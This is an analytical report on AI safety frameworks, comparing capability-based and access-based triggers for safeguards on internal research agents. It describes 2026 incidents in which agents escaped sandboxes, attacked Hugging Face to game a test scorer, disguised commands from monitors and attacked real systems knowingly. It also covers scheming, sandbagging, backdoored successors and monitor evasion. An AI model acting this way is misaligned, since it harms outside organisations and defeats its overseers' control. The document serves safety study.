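The pressure to skip human review also increases with use. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, the same session would take about a fifth of the time. The company would therefore gain most from removing human checks where it uses agents most heavily, which is also where the formula calls for the best safeguards.

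### When the containment fails

The formula needs the share of tasks that can *actually* reach a critical asset, but a developer may know only what it meant to allow. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a configuration error lets 10% of the contained agent's tasks reach critical assets. The expected share is then:

(99% × 0.1%) + (1% × 10%) = 0.199%

A small chance of an error doubles the expected number of undetected harmful actions, from 0.002 to about 0.004 a year. If the error occurs, the expected number for that year is 0.2, a hundred times the original estimate.

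Access deserves attention because it changes the calculated risk so much, but the company can't assume that the agent has only the access it was granted. Half of the risk now comes from access that the company never meant to give. Even if the company removed every permission that lets the agent reach a critical asset, the possibility of unintended access would leave a risk of 0.002, as much as the company originally thought it was accepting.

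The danger is greater if a company drops other safeguards because it has tightly restricted the model's permissions. In a year when those restrictions fail, the company should expect one undetected harmful action without monitoring, compared with 0.2 if monitoring still catches 80% of harmful actions. The company therefore needs evidence that the restrictions work in practice before it relaxes a safeguard, and it should keep some protection that does not depend on them.

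Containment can fail in practice, as the attack on Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI test showed. Organisations also change in ways that make a written policy a poor guide to what they do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which analyses an AI coding agent inside a frontier company, points to policies that drift, reviewers who trust automated work too readily, gaps in monitoring, and oversight that erodes over time, all of which can happen without any change in the model.

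The 1% figure may also be too low for a very capable model, because access restrictions are less effective at containing a strong model than a weak one.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that harmful actions are independent, but copies of one model share weights and may share flaws. If the fleet's 100 harmful actions a year were independent accidents, the safeguards would catch about 80 of them, or roughly three every two weeks. The company would probably investigate well before the end of the year, so the estimate of 20 undetected actions would be too high.

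Now suppose the same average has a different cause. Each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that some shared flaw makes every copy misbehave in every task it performs. The expected number of undetected actions is still 20, but in almost every year nothing happens. In a year when the flaw takes effect, up to 10 million tasks could go wrong, with little warning. The safeguards may also fail together. A monitor that cannot recognise a particular trick will miss it every time rather than one time in five, and a monitor built from the same model may have the same flaw as the agents it watches.

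A model's propensity to act harmfully may also change with its opportunities. A scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, has a reason to behave well until it can achieve something by misbehaving. Its record as a contained agent would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in the fleet. If the chance of a harmful action rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected number of harmful actions across the fleet would rise from 20 to 2,000. Broader permissions could also make harmful actions less likely, because an agent that lacks a permission it needs may try to get around the restriction.

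Developers cannot reliably measure this chance. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

The formula also counts every harmful action equally. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues classify outcomes by how badly they affect people and how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun. Their scale runs from a "deviation", which is relatively easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage but can eventually be contained, to "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction. Twenty deleted log files could matter much less than a 0.002 chance of something irreversible. To compare risks properly, a company would have to estimate each type of harm separately and weight it by severity.

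Other industries set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. But the paper calls estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and warns that a numerical limit could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. It recommends that such estimates inform decisions but not determine them.

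Comparing deployments is a sensible way to use this formula. Nobody knows the true chance of a harmful action, but if it is the same in both deployments, it cancels out. The fleet is 10,000 times as risky whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding which deployments need the most protection than for showing that any of them is safe. Even the comparison could be wrong if the model behaves differently when it has more to gain.

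### What is particular to AI research

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, points out that AI research is both something a model can do and something a company can use it for. The risk of sabotage depends on the use, because a research agent may work on the systems that shape later models and on the tests meant to reveal those models' faults.

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) sets three conditions for the threat it describes: the company uses the system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and it is misaligned and prone to scheme. Only the second concerns capability. The map does not assume that the system performs every action perfectly or avoids detection.

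Stix et al. and Pistillo et al. describe several ways such a system could do harm. In many of them, the effects could take a long time to appear.

| What the agent works on | What it could do | Why people might notice late |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and reward models, which score a model's answers during training | Make the next model misaligned, or give it a hidden backdoor | The flaw may appear only after training, or only in rare situations |
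| Evaluations | Make an unsafe successor appear safe | The company relies on the same tests to find the problem |
| Safety research | Slow it down, or approve experiments that waste resources | Failed or slow research is normal |
| Monitoring | Alter it so that it misses certain actions | A lack of alerts looks like good behaviour |
| Computing infrastructure | Make concealed copies of itself or gain wider privileges | The copies may do nothing harmful at first |

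A model could also acquire this access gradually. Stix and colleagues imagine a system with the broad mission to "improve AI R&D". It first cuts the cost of training to a third, so its developers give it harder work, more resources and more autonomy. It then runs into obstacles, such as lengthy ethics reviews and people who want to change its goals. Quietly working around one of them improves its results, and rewarding those results also reinforces the evasion. Over time, avoiding oversight and gathering resources become habits. To its developers, the system looks successful and worthy of more trust.

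The scenario is hypothetical, but the difficulty with expanding a system's access because of a good record is real. An aligned system and a patient scheming one could have the same record, so the developers would also need evidence about how the system got its results.

The harm can also compound. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which misaligned agents influence the training of their successors and sabotage the tests that would expose them, so each generation passes the problem on to a more capable one. The formula cannot represent this because it treats each year separately. If one undetected action this year made the next model ten times as likely to take harmful actions, the fleet's expected figure for the following year would rise from 20 to 200.

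Faster AI research leaves less time to catch a flaw in one model before it spreads to the next. Stix and colleagues give an example in which the efficiency of AI algorithms normally triples in a year. If AI raises the annual gain to a factor of nine, a company makes a year's usual progress in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. If it also replaces its models about twice as often, it has about half as long to test each one before starting work on the next. A flaw that takes eight months to discover might previously have affected only one generation of models, but at this pace it could already have spread to another.

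*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes this time limit in its definition of loss of control. People have lost control of an internal deployment when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company could lose control even if it could eventually undo every change.

Outsiders are also less likely to catch problems when a model is deployed only inside a company. When a public product misbehaves, users notice and companies often fix it, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). The public gets no comparable signal from internal use, even though that use shapes the products they will later receive.

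Claims about the most extreme of these pathways warrant caution. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for most of the components required for loss of control, though it considers the uncertainty large enough to justify continued study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that AI systems could not yet combine the necessary abilities robustly over long periods in the real world. That assessment predates the summer's incidents, but none of them came close to a misalignment cycle. Pistillo and colleagues themselves report that people still set the broad direction of research and make the most important decisions.

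There is a case for stronger safeguards around research agents even if the whole cycle never occurs. An agent without hidden goals could still corrupt an evaluation by mistake, and the company might then give its next model access based on a false result.

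## What have tests and incidents inside AI companies shown?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September, a model in an OpenAI training run got out of its environment. In every case except AISI's, the agents had more access than their operators meant to give them.

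| Case | Intended access | Actual access | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber tests, July | A sandbox with no internet and no contact between agents | The internet, a shared message board, Hugging Face's systems and an OpenAI research cluster | Sandbox and general security alerts; misuse filters off and no misalignment monitoring |
| OpenAI, training run, September | An isolated environment | The live internet | Isolation and misalignment monitoring |
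| Anthropic, cyber tests, from April | A simulated network with no internet | The live internet and the systems of three organisations | Safety training; misuse filters and usual monitoring off |
| AISI, cyber tests, July | A simulated network and the open internet | The same | Sandbox and general security alerts; misuse filters off |

Misuse filters block dangerous activity, such as cyberattacks. Testers switch them off to find out what the model itself can do.

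### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), each agent had a sandbox with programming tools but no direct internet connection. The agents could also reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages and had its own limited internet connection. Agents used previously unknown flaws in this service to get out of their sandboxes. They also used the service to leave one another messages.

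OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure.

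The agents did this to pass the test. OpenAI says they were mainly looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mostly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the correct flag but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

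A research model that only a few OpenAI staff used carried out most of the attack. OpenAI never intended to release it, so a check at public release would not have applied. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, reproduced one of the break-ins and copied some private data.

### Why OpenAI did not stop it sooner

OpenAI had concentrated its misalignment monitoring on the workloads it judged riskiest, leaving out some runs where a model had tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that this monitoring did not run on the ExploitGym tests.

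That choice would have been easier to defend if the sandbox had worked. With the misuse filters also off, OpenAI was relying heavily on the sandbox, and when it failed, the company had only general security alerts. OpenAI could have made the same mistake under a rule that matched safeguards to each deployment's access, because these agents were supposed to have no internet access.

A capability label alone would not have helped much either. OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym to find out how capable a model is and which safeguards it needs, so the research model caused the damage while the company was still measuring its capabilities. Sol would have had the same label in the test and in the commercial product, even though the product had filters and instructions that the test version lacked.

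OpenAI had warning signs as early as late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised them that they did not need to stop it. After the package service failed on 4 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

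The leaks also affected later models. The research model was in training while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI found that the model had sometimes earned rewards by probing its surroundings in unintended ways, and that it did so more often as one of its training runs went on. A containment failure can therefore make a model more likely to look for further failures. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. Nobody had granted that access, so a list of each deployment's permissions would not have included it.

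Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the incidents during training and the company's own response. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, which complicates monitoring, though they did so only on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its monitors see, and it is unclear how to reconcile the two findings.

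### The replay test and the September escape

In October OpenAI published a test of the monitoring it had expanded since the attack. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity with the new monitors running. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

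This is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing itself on a case it already knew. It had studied these transcripts for weeks and, to review them, had tuned its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour. Diario TI notes that nobody had published an independent validation. Because the test used recordings, it also couldn't show how a model would react to being watched, or whether staff would have acted on the alert, which they did not do on 27 June.

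The elapsed time also depends on which escape it is measured from. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the public internet early on 8 July and extracted Hugging Face's credentials just over three days later. The replay's timing therefore seems to start from a later escape, probably the one on the night of 9 July.

Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether its first layer of detectors recognises unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so the company sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the next layer. If a new kind of misbehaviour appeared in one piece of unflagged traffic, the sample would have a 1 in 20 chance of including it. If it appeared in 50 pieces, sampled independently, the chance of including at least one would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, though the next layer would still have to recognise the misbehaviour.

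The September incident is a better test because nobody knew about it in advance. During a training run, a model used a network configuration error to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today reports that the training run was still under way, so the team could investigate as it happened. In July, more than 11 days passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

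OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. The episode is evidence for monitoring and against relying on isolation, since a simple configuration error let a model out even though OpenAI had spent the weeks after the July attack strengthening its sandboxes. One success does not show how often the monitors work, because OpenAI can report only the escapes it notices.

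### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic started looking for similar problems after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest was in April, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about three months.

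Irregular, an outside testing company, provided the simulated networks. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew it was open. The models had their normal safety training but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its public products.

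Three models behaved differently when they encountered signs that their targets were real:

- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
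- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers this consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that it was not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence that their targets were real, so the improvement could easily be a coincidence. The six runs are about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, but that is not a reliable measure of how often this happens, because Anthropic does not say in how many runs the connection was open.

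Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of how the runs began, since the company had told Claude to attack and had given it false information about where it was. It is less convincing for the four of the six runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real. In all six, the safeguards depended on an incorrect description of the model's access. Anthropic now accepts that a test containing only fictional scenarios can look low-risk when it is not. It also believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, which would mean the same model was safer in public use than in the test.

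### AISI's runs with live internet access

The AISI case is different because the agents had the access they were meant to have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

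In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

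| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The models behaved very differently with similar access, which supports keeping some measure of the model itself in any rule about safeguards. The percentages are rough, however. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents reused accounts and instructions it had left online, so the runs were not independent. Errors in some prompts also made it look as if agents could complete the task only by going out of bounds, although agents misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

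On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The models had become more capable while their access stayed the same, so a rule requiring a review only when an agent received new permissions would not have prompted one. A capability threshold could have done so if crossing it had required AISI to reconsider the access it already allowed.

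### Has anyone held the model fixed?

None of these cases isolated the effect of affordances. To do that, an experimenter would give one model the same tasks many times, vary a single condition, such as internet access or human approval, and count the harmful actions.

OpenAI came closest after the July attack, when it built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. It ran the test in two set-ups. One used the simple prompts that OpenAI gives research models, and the other used the system prompt and surrounding software of a commercial product. In preliminary experiments, the rate in the commercial set-up could fall to less than 1% of the rate in the research set-up.

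This result challenges the assumption in the earlier worked example that the chance of a harmful action stays the same across deployments. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. The commercial prompt for its coding product encourages the model to stay within bounds, which affects the model's propensity, not its permissions. OpenAI also refers to ChatGPT's set-up in some places and its coding product's set-up in another. Its use of "can" suggests that the hundredfold drop may be the best result and not the average.

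OpenAI also found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to use the message board, and some had far larger allowances than its customers get. Time without review is an affordance, so this finding is relevant, but it comes from the runs in the incident and not from an experiment designed to test the effect of working time. Task difficulty mattered too. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

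OpenAI ran its "auto-review" oversight system on recordings from the attack. In this system, a second model checks risky actions before they happen. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording OpenAI tested. Like the replay, this test can't show what the agents would have done next if the system had blocked them.

### How much carries over to AI research?

These cases prove that such failures can happen, but they don't show how often, because there are few of them and the organisations chose which to disclose. Anthropic might not have looked for its incidents without OpenAI's announcement. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they "do not establish an industry pattern". AISI's report came soon afterwards, and on the same day Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)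 described further cases from a second outside tester. This later evidence is not fully independent of the companies' own disclosures, since AISI's 19 actions came from the same two models that had already appeared in them.

Cyber tests are also unusual because they instruct a model to attack something, often without the usual filters, and may include tasks it cannot complete honestly. An AI research agent has no instructions to attack anything, but it starts with legitimate access to valuable systems. Harmful actions could therefore be much more common in these tests than in research, while a single one in research might do more damage.

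Some of the evidence comes from work other than cyber tests. The earliest attempts to get around OpenAI's restrictions in May happened during ordinary training tasks. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet and another needed a protein database, but neither could reach the files it required. The long-running model that OpenAI paused, described earlier, had been doing open-ended work, including mathematics. IT Brief UK reports that the company rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring limited access. According to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*, the failures that remained in replays with the new safeguards were low in severity. They included starting a coding session with more permissions than needed and exploring other computing resources for no clear reason.

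The July attack also has a more direct connection to AI research, because corrupting an evaluation is one of the main ways a research agent could do harm. Hundreds of agents worked together to deceive the scorer of a test that OpenAI uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. They failed to improve their scores, and nothing suggests that they were trying to help a later model. They had no long-term plan and were only trying to pass the test.

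None of the cases involved an agent sabotaging its successor's training, so they do not test the most serious threat. After the July attack, METR called for independent investigations into what causes such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. If companies recorded the same details for ordinary research deployments, including those where nothing went wrong, outsiders could begin to compare how one model behaves with different levels of access.

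## What is the case for keeping capability as the trigger?

A framework could reasonably keep capability as its trigger even if what a model can access affects how dangerous it is. A developer can test what a model is able to do before anyone has decided how to use it, and anyone who obtains the weights also obtains those abilities. Access, by contrast, is easy to change or describe misleadingly.

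### Capability is easier to measure than risk

A capability trigger relies on the inability argument described earlier, that a model unable to do the harm is safe no matter who uses it or what permissions it has.

The main alternative is a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer will accept. In the British nuclear industry, for example, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Such a limit would automatically account for access, because access changes how likely harm is.

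In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider risk thresholds better in principle but too hard to apply reliably. They recommend that companies:

1. define risk thresholds
2. use them to help set capability thresholds
3. rely primarily on the capability thresholds when making decisions

Risk estimates are unreliable partly because there is little data from past incidents. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about malicious actors. The paper describes the results of model evaluations as "significantly less uncertain".

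Estimates of the risk are still very uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model increased that damage by 1%, the extra harm would be $5 billion a year on the central estimate, but anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion across the interval. A company with a limit of $3 billion could not tell whether the model had exceeded it. Many of the other inputs are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions, and they found too little evidence to propose a figure for biological weapons. The paper uses its cyber estimates to help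 decide where to set capability thresholds, and leaves release decisions out of the calculation.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, describes capability thresholds as an "effective compromise". They track danger more closely than training-compute thresholds and are easier to measure than risk. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, makes no formal recommendation. The brief adds that capability thresholds alone may miss how people could use a system after its release.

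These sources support a capability-only framework less than they might seem to. Koessler and her co-authors want companies to use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds they rely on, and companies have largely skipped that step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16% for how it sets a risk tolerance, partly because OpenAI defines "severe harm" but does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition. Without that link, it is hard to judge whether staying below a threshold keeps the risk acceptable.

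The three researchers also criticised companies for asking whether a capability could cause great harm without asking how likely that harm was. They worried that this would make thresholds too strict, because malicious actors might never get access to the model. For an internal research agent, thresholds could instead be too lenient, because the agent may have far more access than the people who set them expected.

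Capability tests also make assumptions about access. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that companies often don't make clear whether a threshold refers to a model's raw ability or its ability in a particular setting. A model may be able to automate an attack for an expert but not for a novice, so simply calling it "capable" hides an assumption about the user.

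The tests have also become less conclusive since 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that the company's preset capability levels proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

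Anthropic introduced the relevant safeguards anyway. It says its policy prompted it to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. This is perhaps the best practical evidence for capability triggers. An imprecise trigger can still work if the developer acts when it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

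### Stolen weights

A developer can limit what a model has access to only while it controls the model. Someone who steals the weights can run them on other machines, connect any tools, remove the monitoring and train away the refusals. How strongly the developer protects the weights should therefore depend on what the model could do with the affordances a thief could give it.

Suppose a company has a very powerful model in a sealed test environment and a weaker one that its staff use every day with broad permissions. If security depended on access, the company would guard the weaker model more closely, although a thief would probably prefer the more powerful one. The same problem arises when a company withholds a model from the public. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new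 advanced models. Such a pause keeps customers from misusing a model, but its weights are just as useful to anyone who steals them.

Most companies already accept this reasoning. METR compared 12 policies and found measures to secure model weights in 11 of them. The developers promise to stop more sophisticated attackers as their models become more dangerous.

The formula used by Anterola and colleagues can show why tighter access is no substitute for security. They multiply expected harm by an exposure factor that depends on how a company releases a model. Access through a public interface counts as 1 and restricted access as less than 1. Openly published weights can count as more than 1, because anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into autonomous tools. A thief gets the same freedoms, though at first only the thief has them. With invented values of 0.1 for a restricted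 deployment and 3 for stolen weights, and a 1% chance of theft in a given year, the expected exposure is:

(99% × 0.1) + (1% × 3) = 0.129

Theft contributes 0.03, or about 23% of the total. If the company cuts the exposure of its own deployment to 0.01, the total falls to about 0.04, and theft makes up 75% of it. Switching the deployment off would still leave the 0.03 from theft, as long as the company kept the weights.

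This argument is convincing for weight security, but it does not establish how a company should oversee an agent that already has legitimate access to the training code. Some security measures would restrict such an agent too, including the mandatory review of production code and the temporary access to weights, with as few permissions as possible, that Anthropic planned in 2024. But in May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop, and a capable agent with legitimate credentials is more like such an insider than an outside thief.

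Each system or agent that can read the weights also adds a possible route for theft, so a company that gives more agents this access has to do more to reach the same level of security.

Security may be insufficient for the most dangerous models, whatever the company does. Anthropic cites a RAND report whose highest security level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. RAND judged this level "currently not possible". A developer that expected a model to need such protection would have to decide whether to train it at all. Only a forecast of the model's capabilities could prompt that decision in time, because a model has no permissions to review before it exists.

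### Access that keeps changing

A model's weights change only when someone trains it, but its access can change every day, as engineers add a credential, raise a compute limit or remove an approval step. If every change in access required a review, staff would soon face so many reviews that they might approve changes automatically. If only large changes required one, many small changes could add up unnoticed.

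For example, a company might require a review whenever a single change increases the number of critical systems an agent can reach by 25% or more. Twenty successive 10% increases would each avoid a review, but together they would multiply that number by about 6.7 (1.1^20).

The company may also lose track of what its agents are doing. Zinner quotes a warning from Anthropic's prospectus that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work. A capable model may also gain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A capability assessment can allow for this because it covers what the model could do with access it does not yet have.

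Developers can solve the problem of small changes fairly easily by comparing the agent's access with what it had at the last full review. In the example, the third change would then trigger a new review, because 1.1^3 is about 1.33. Developers need the same precaution for capability, since minor model updates can also add up.

Measured capability can also change while a model's weights stay fixed, because tests can miss abilities. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much capability. Its policy had also called for a sixfold safety margin in scaling, but its methods could not confidently predict such a margin, so the company relied on observation and rough predictions.

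Because access is hard to track, there is good reason to have a minimum level of protection that does not depend on it. Capability can set that minimum, and broader access can add requirements. If the company misjudges an agent's permissions, or the agent gets around them, some safeguards remain. The minimum protects less when a company gives an existing model new powers, because the model's capability level may not change.

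### Labels and verification

A rule based on use gives a company a reason to describe its uses favourably. A company that decides for itself which uses are high-risk, as Google does, could call an agent a coding assistant even if the agent's code went straight into the training system. Outsiders would rarely know, because they cannot see internal agents' activity or permissions.

A fixed capability threshold seems to leave companies less room for interpretation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes Anthropic's earlier policy as a "binary trigger", under which the company would stop training a model that reached the threshold unless it could be certain of safety. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the replacement policy is so flexible that "the central principle is trust". Rules about access could increase this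 reliance on trust by giving companies more categories to interpret.

But capability thresholds also require a lot of trust. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often use private internal tests, so it is difficult for others to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic, as described earlier, found it increasingly subjective to rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold. Surveying employees does not easily solve this problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like Anthropic's. It also criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

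A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, and METR had to consider this possibility when it evaluated GPT-5 before the model's release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, although the review also found many cases of cheating. METR gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Even this outside test of capability therefore depended partly on what the developer told the testers.

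The problem may grow as models improve. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and might more often recognise when they are being tested. A model that hid its abilities well enough would stay below a capability threshold and avoid the safeguards attached to it. It could not hide its account permissions this way, although it might hide access gained by other means.

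Permissions are also easier to check than purposes. An auditor inside the company could look up whether an agent's account can change the training code, then attempt a harmless change from that account to see whether the system blocks it. Establishing whether a project counts as "high-risk" is much harder. A rule that refers to specific permissions could therefore give a company less room to relabel its projects.

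Such an audit would need the company's cooperation, but companies have already given outsiders some access of this kind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the misalignment risks from agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR stated that, apart from any exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot does not show that outsiders could find a deployment a company wanted to conceal, but a company could conceal an unreleased model from capability testers just as easily.

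### The cost to safety research

Stricter rules for autonomous use could slow down safety research. Safety researchers also need agents to run experiments, search for flaws in models and read large numbers of transcripts, as METR and Redwood did in their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. If researchers had to wait for approval at every step, they might learn about a danger too late.

Monitoring and human approval could slow safety research substantially. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute bill, as OpenAI estimated, a safety team with 1,000 hours of chip time would have about 833 hours (1,000 ÷ 1.2) left for research. Waiting for human approval could slow the work even more.

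How much this matters depends on how much the rule also slows capabilities research. If it slowed all capabilities research by the same proportion as safety research, the next dangerous model would arrive later, and safety researchers could finish about as much work before then. They would finish less if their work relied more heavily on autonomous agents than capabilities research does, or if competitors ignored the rule.

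A developer can also make exceptions for safety work. In 2024 Anthropic planned to adjust its usual safeguards for purposes such as safety testing, after checking that the partner was trustworthy and the work was beneficial. This vetting would partly make up for the weaker safeguards. Amodei's 14-day wait needs no such exception, because it restricts only capabilities research.

Exceptions need care, however, because vetting a researcher establishes little about the agent they are using. An exception could reasonably remove filters that prevent researchers from studying dangerous behaviour, as OpenAI did for its July tests, while keeping the agent contained and monitored. Safety research could also be a target for sabotage, so a blanket exemption would leave some of the most sensitive work unprotected.

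The cost of safeguards is therefore a reason to make them cheaper and apply them selectively, but a poor reason to base them on capability alone. If every use of a highly capable model required the same strict protection, a safety researcher asking it questions in a chat window would face the same burden as a team running thousands of agents. Safeguards that depend on access could spare the researcher that burden.

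### Trigger or only measure?

Choosing what triggers an assessment is separate from choosing what determines the strength of safeguards. The arguments for using capability differ in how strongly they support it for each choice.

| Argument | Capability as a trigger | Capability as the only measure of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Capability is easier to test than risk | Supports it, if developers act cautiously when results are unclear | Gives little support, because a test leaves out how a company will use the model |
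| A thief supplies the affordances | Supports it | Supports it for the standard of weight security, but not for the oversight of agents |
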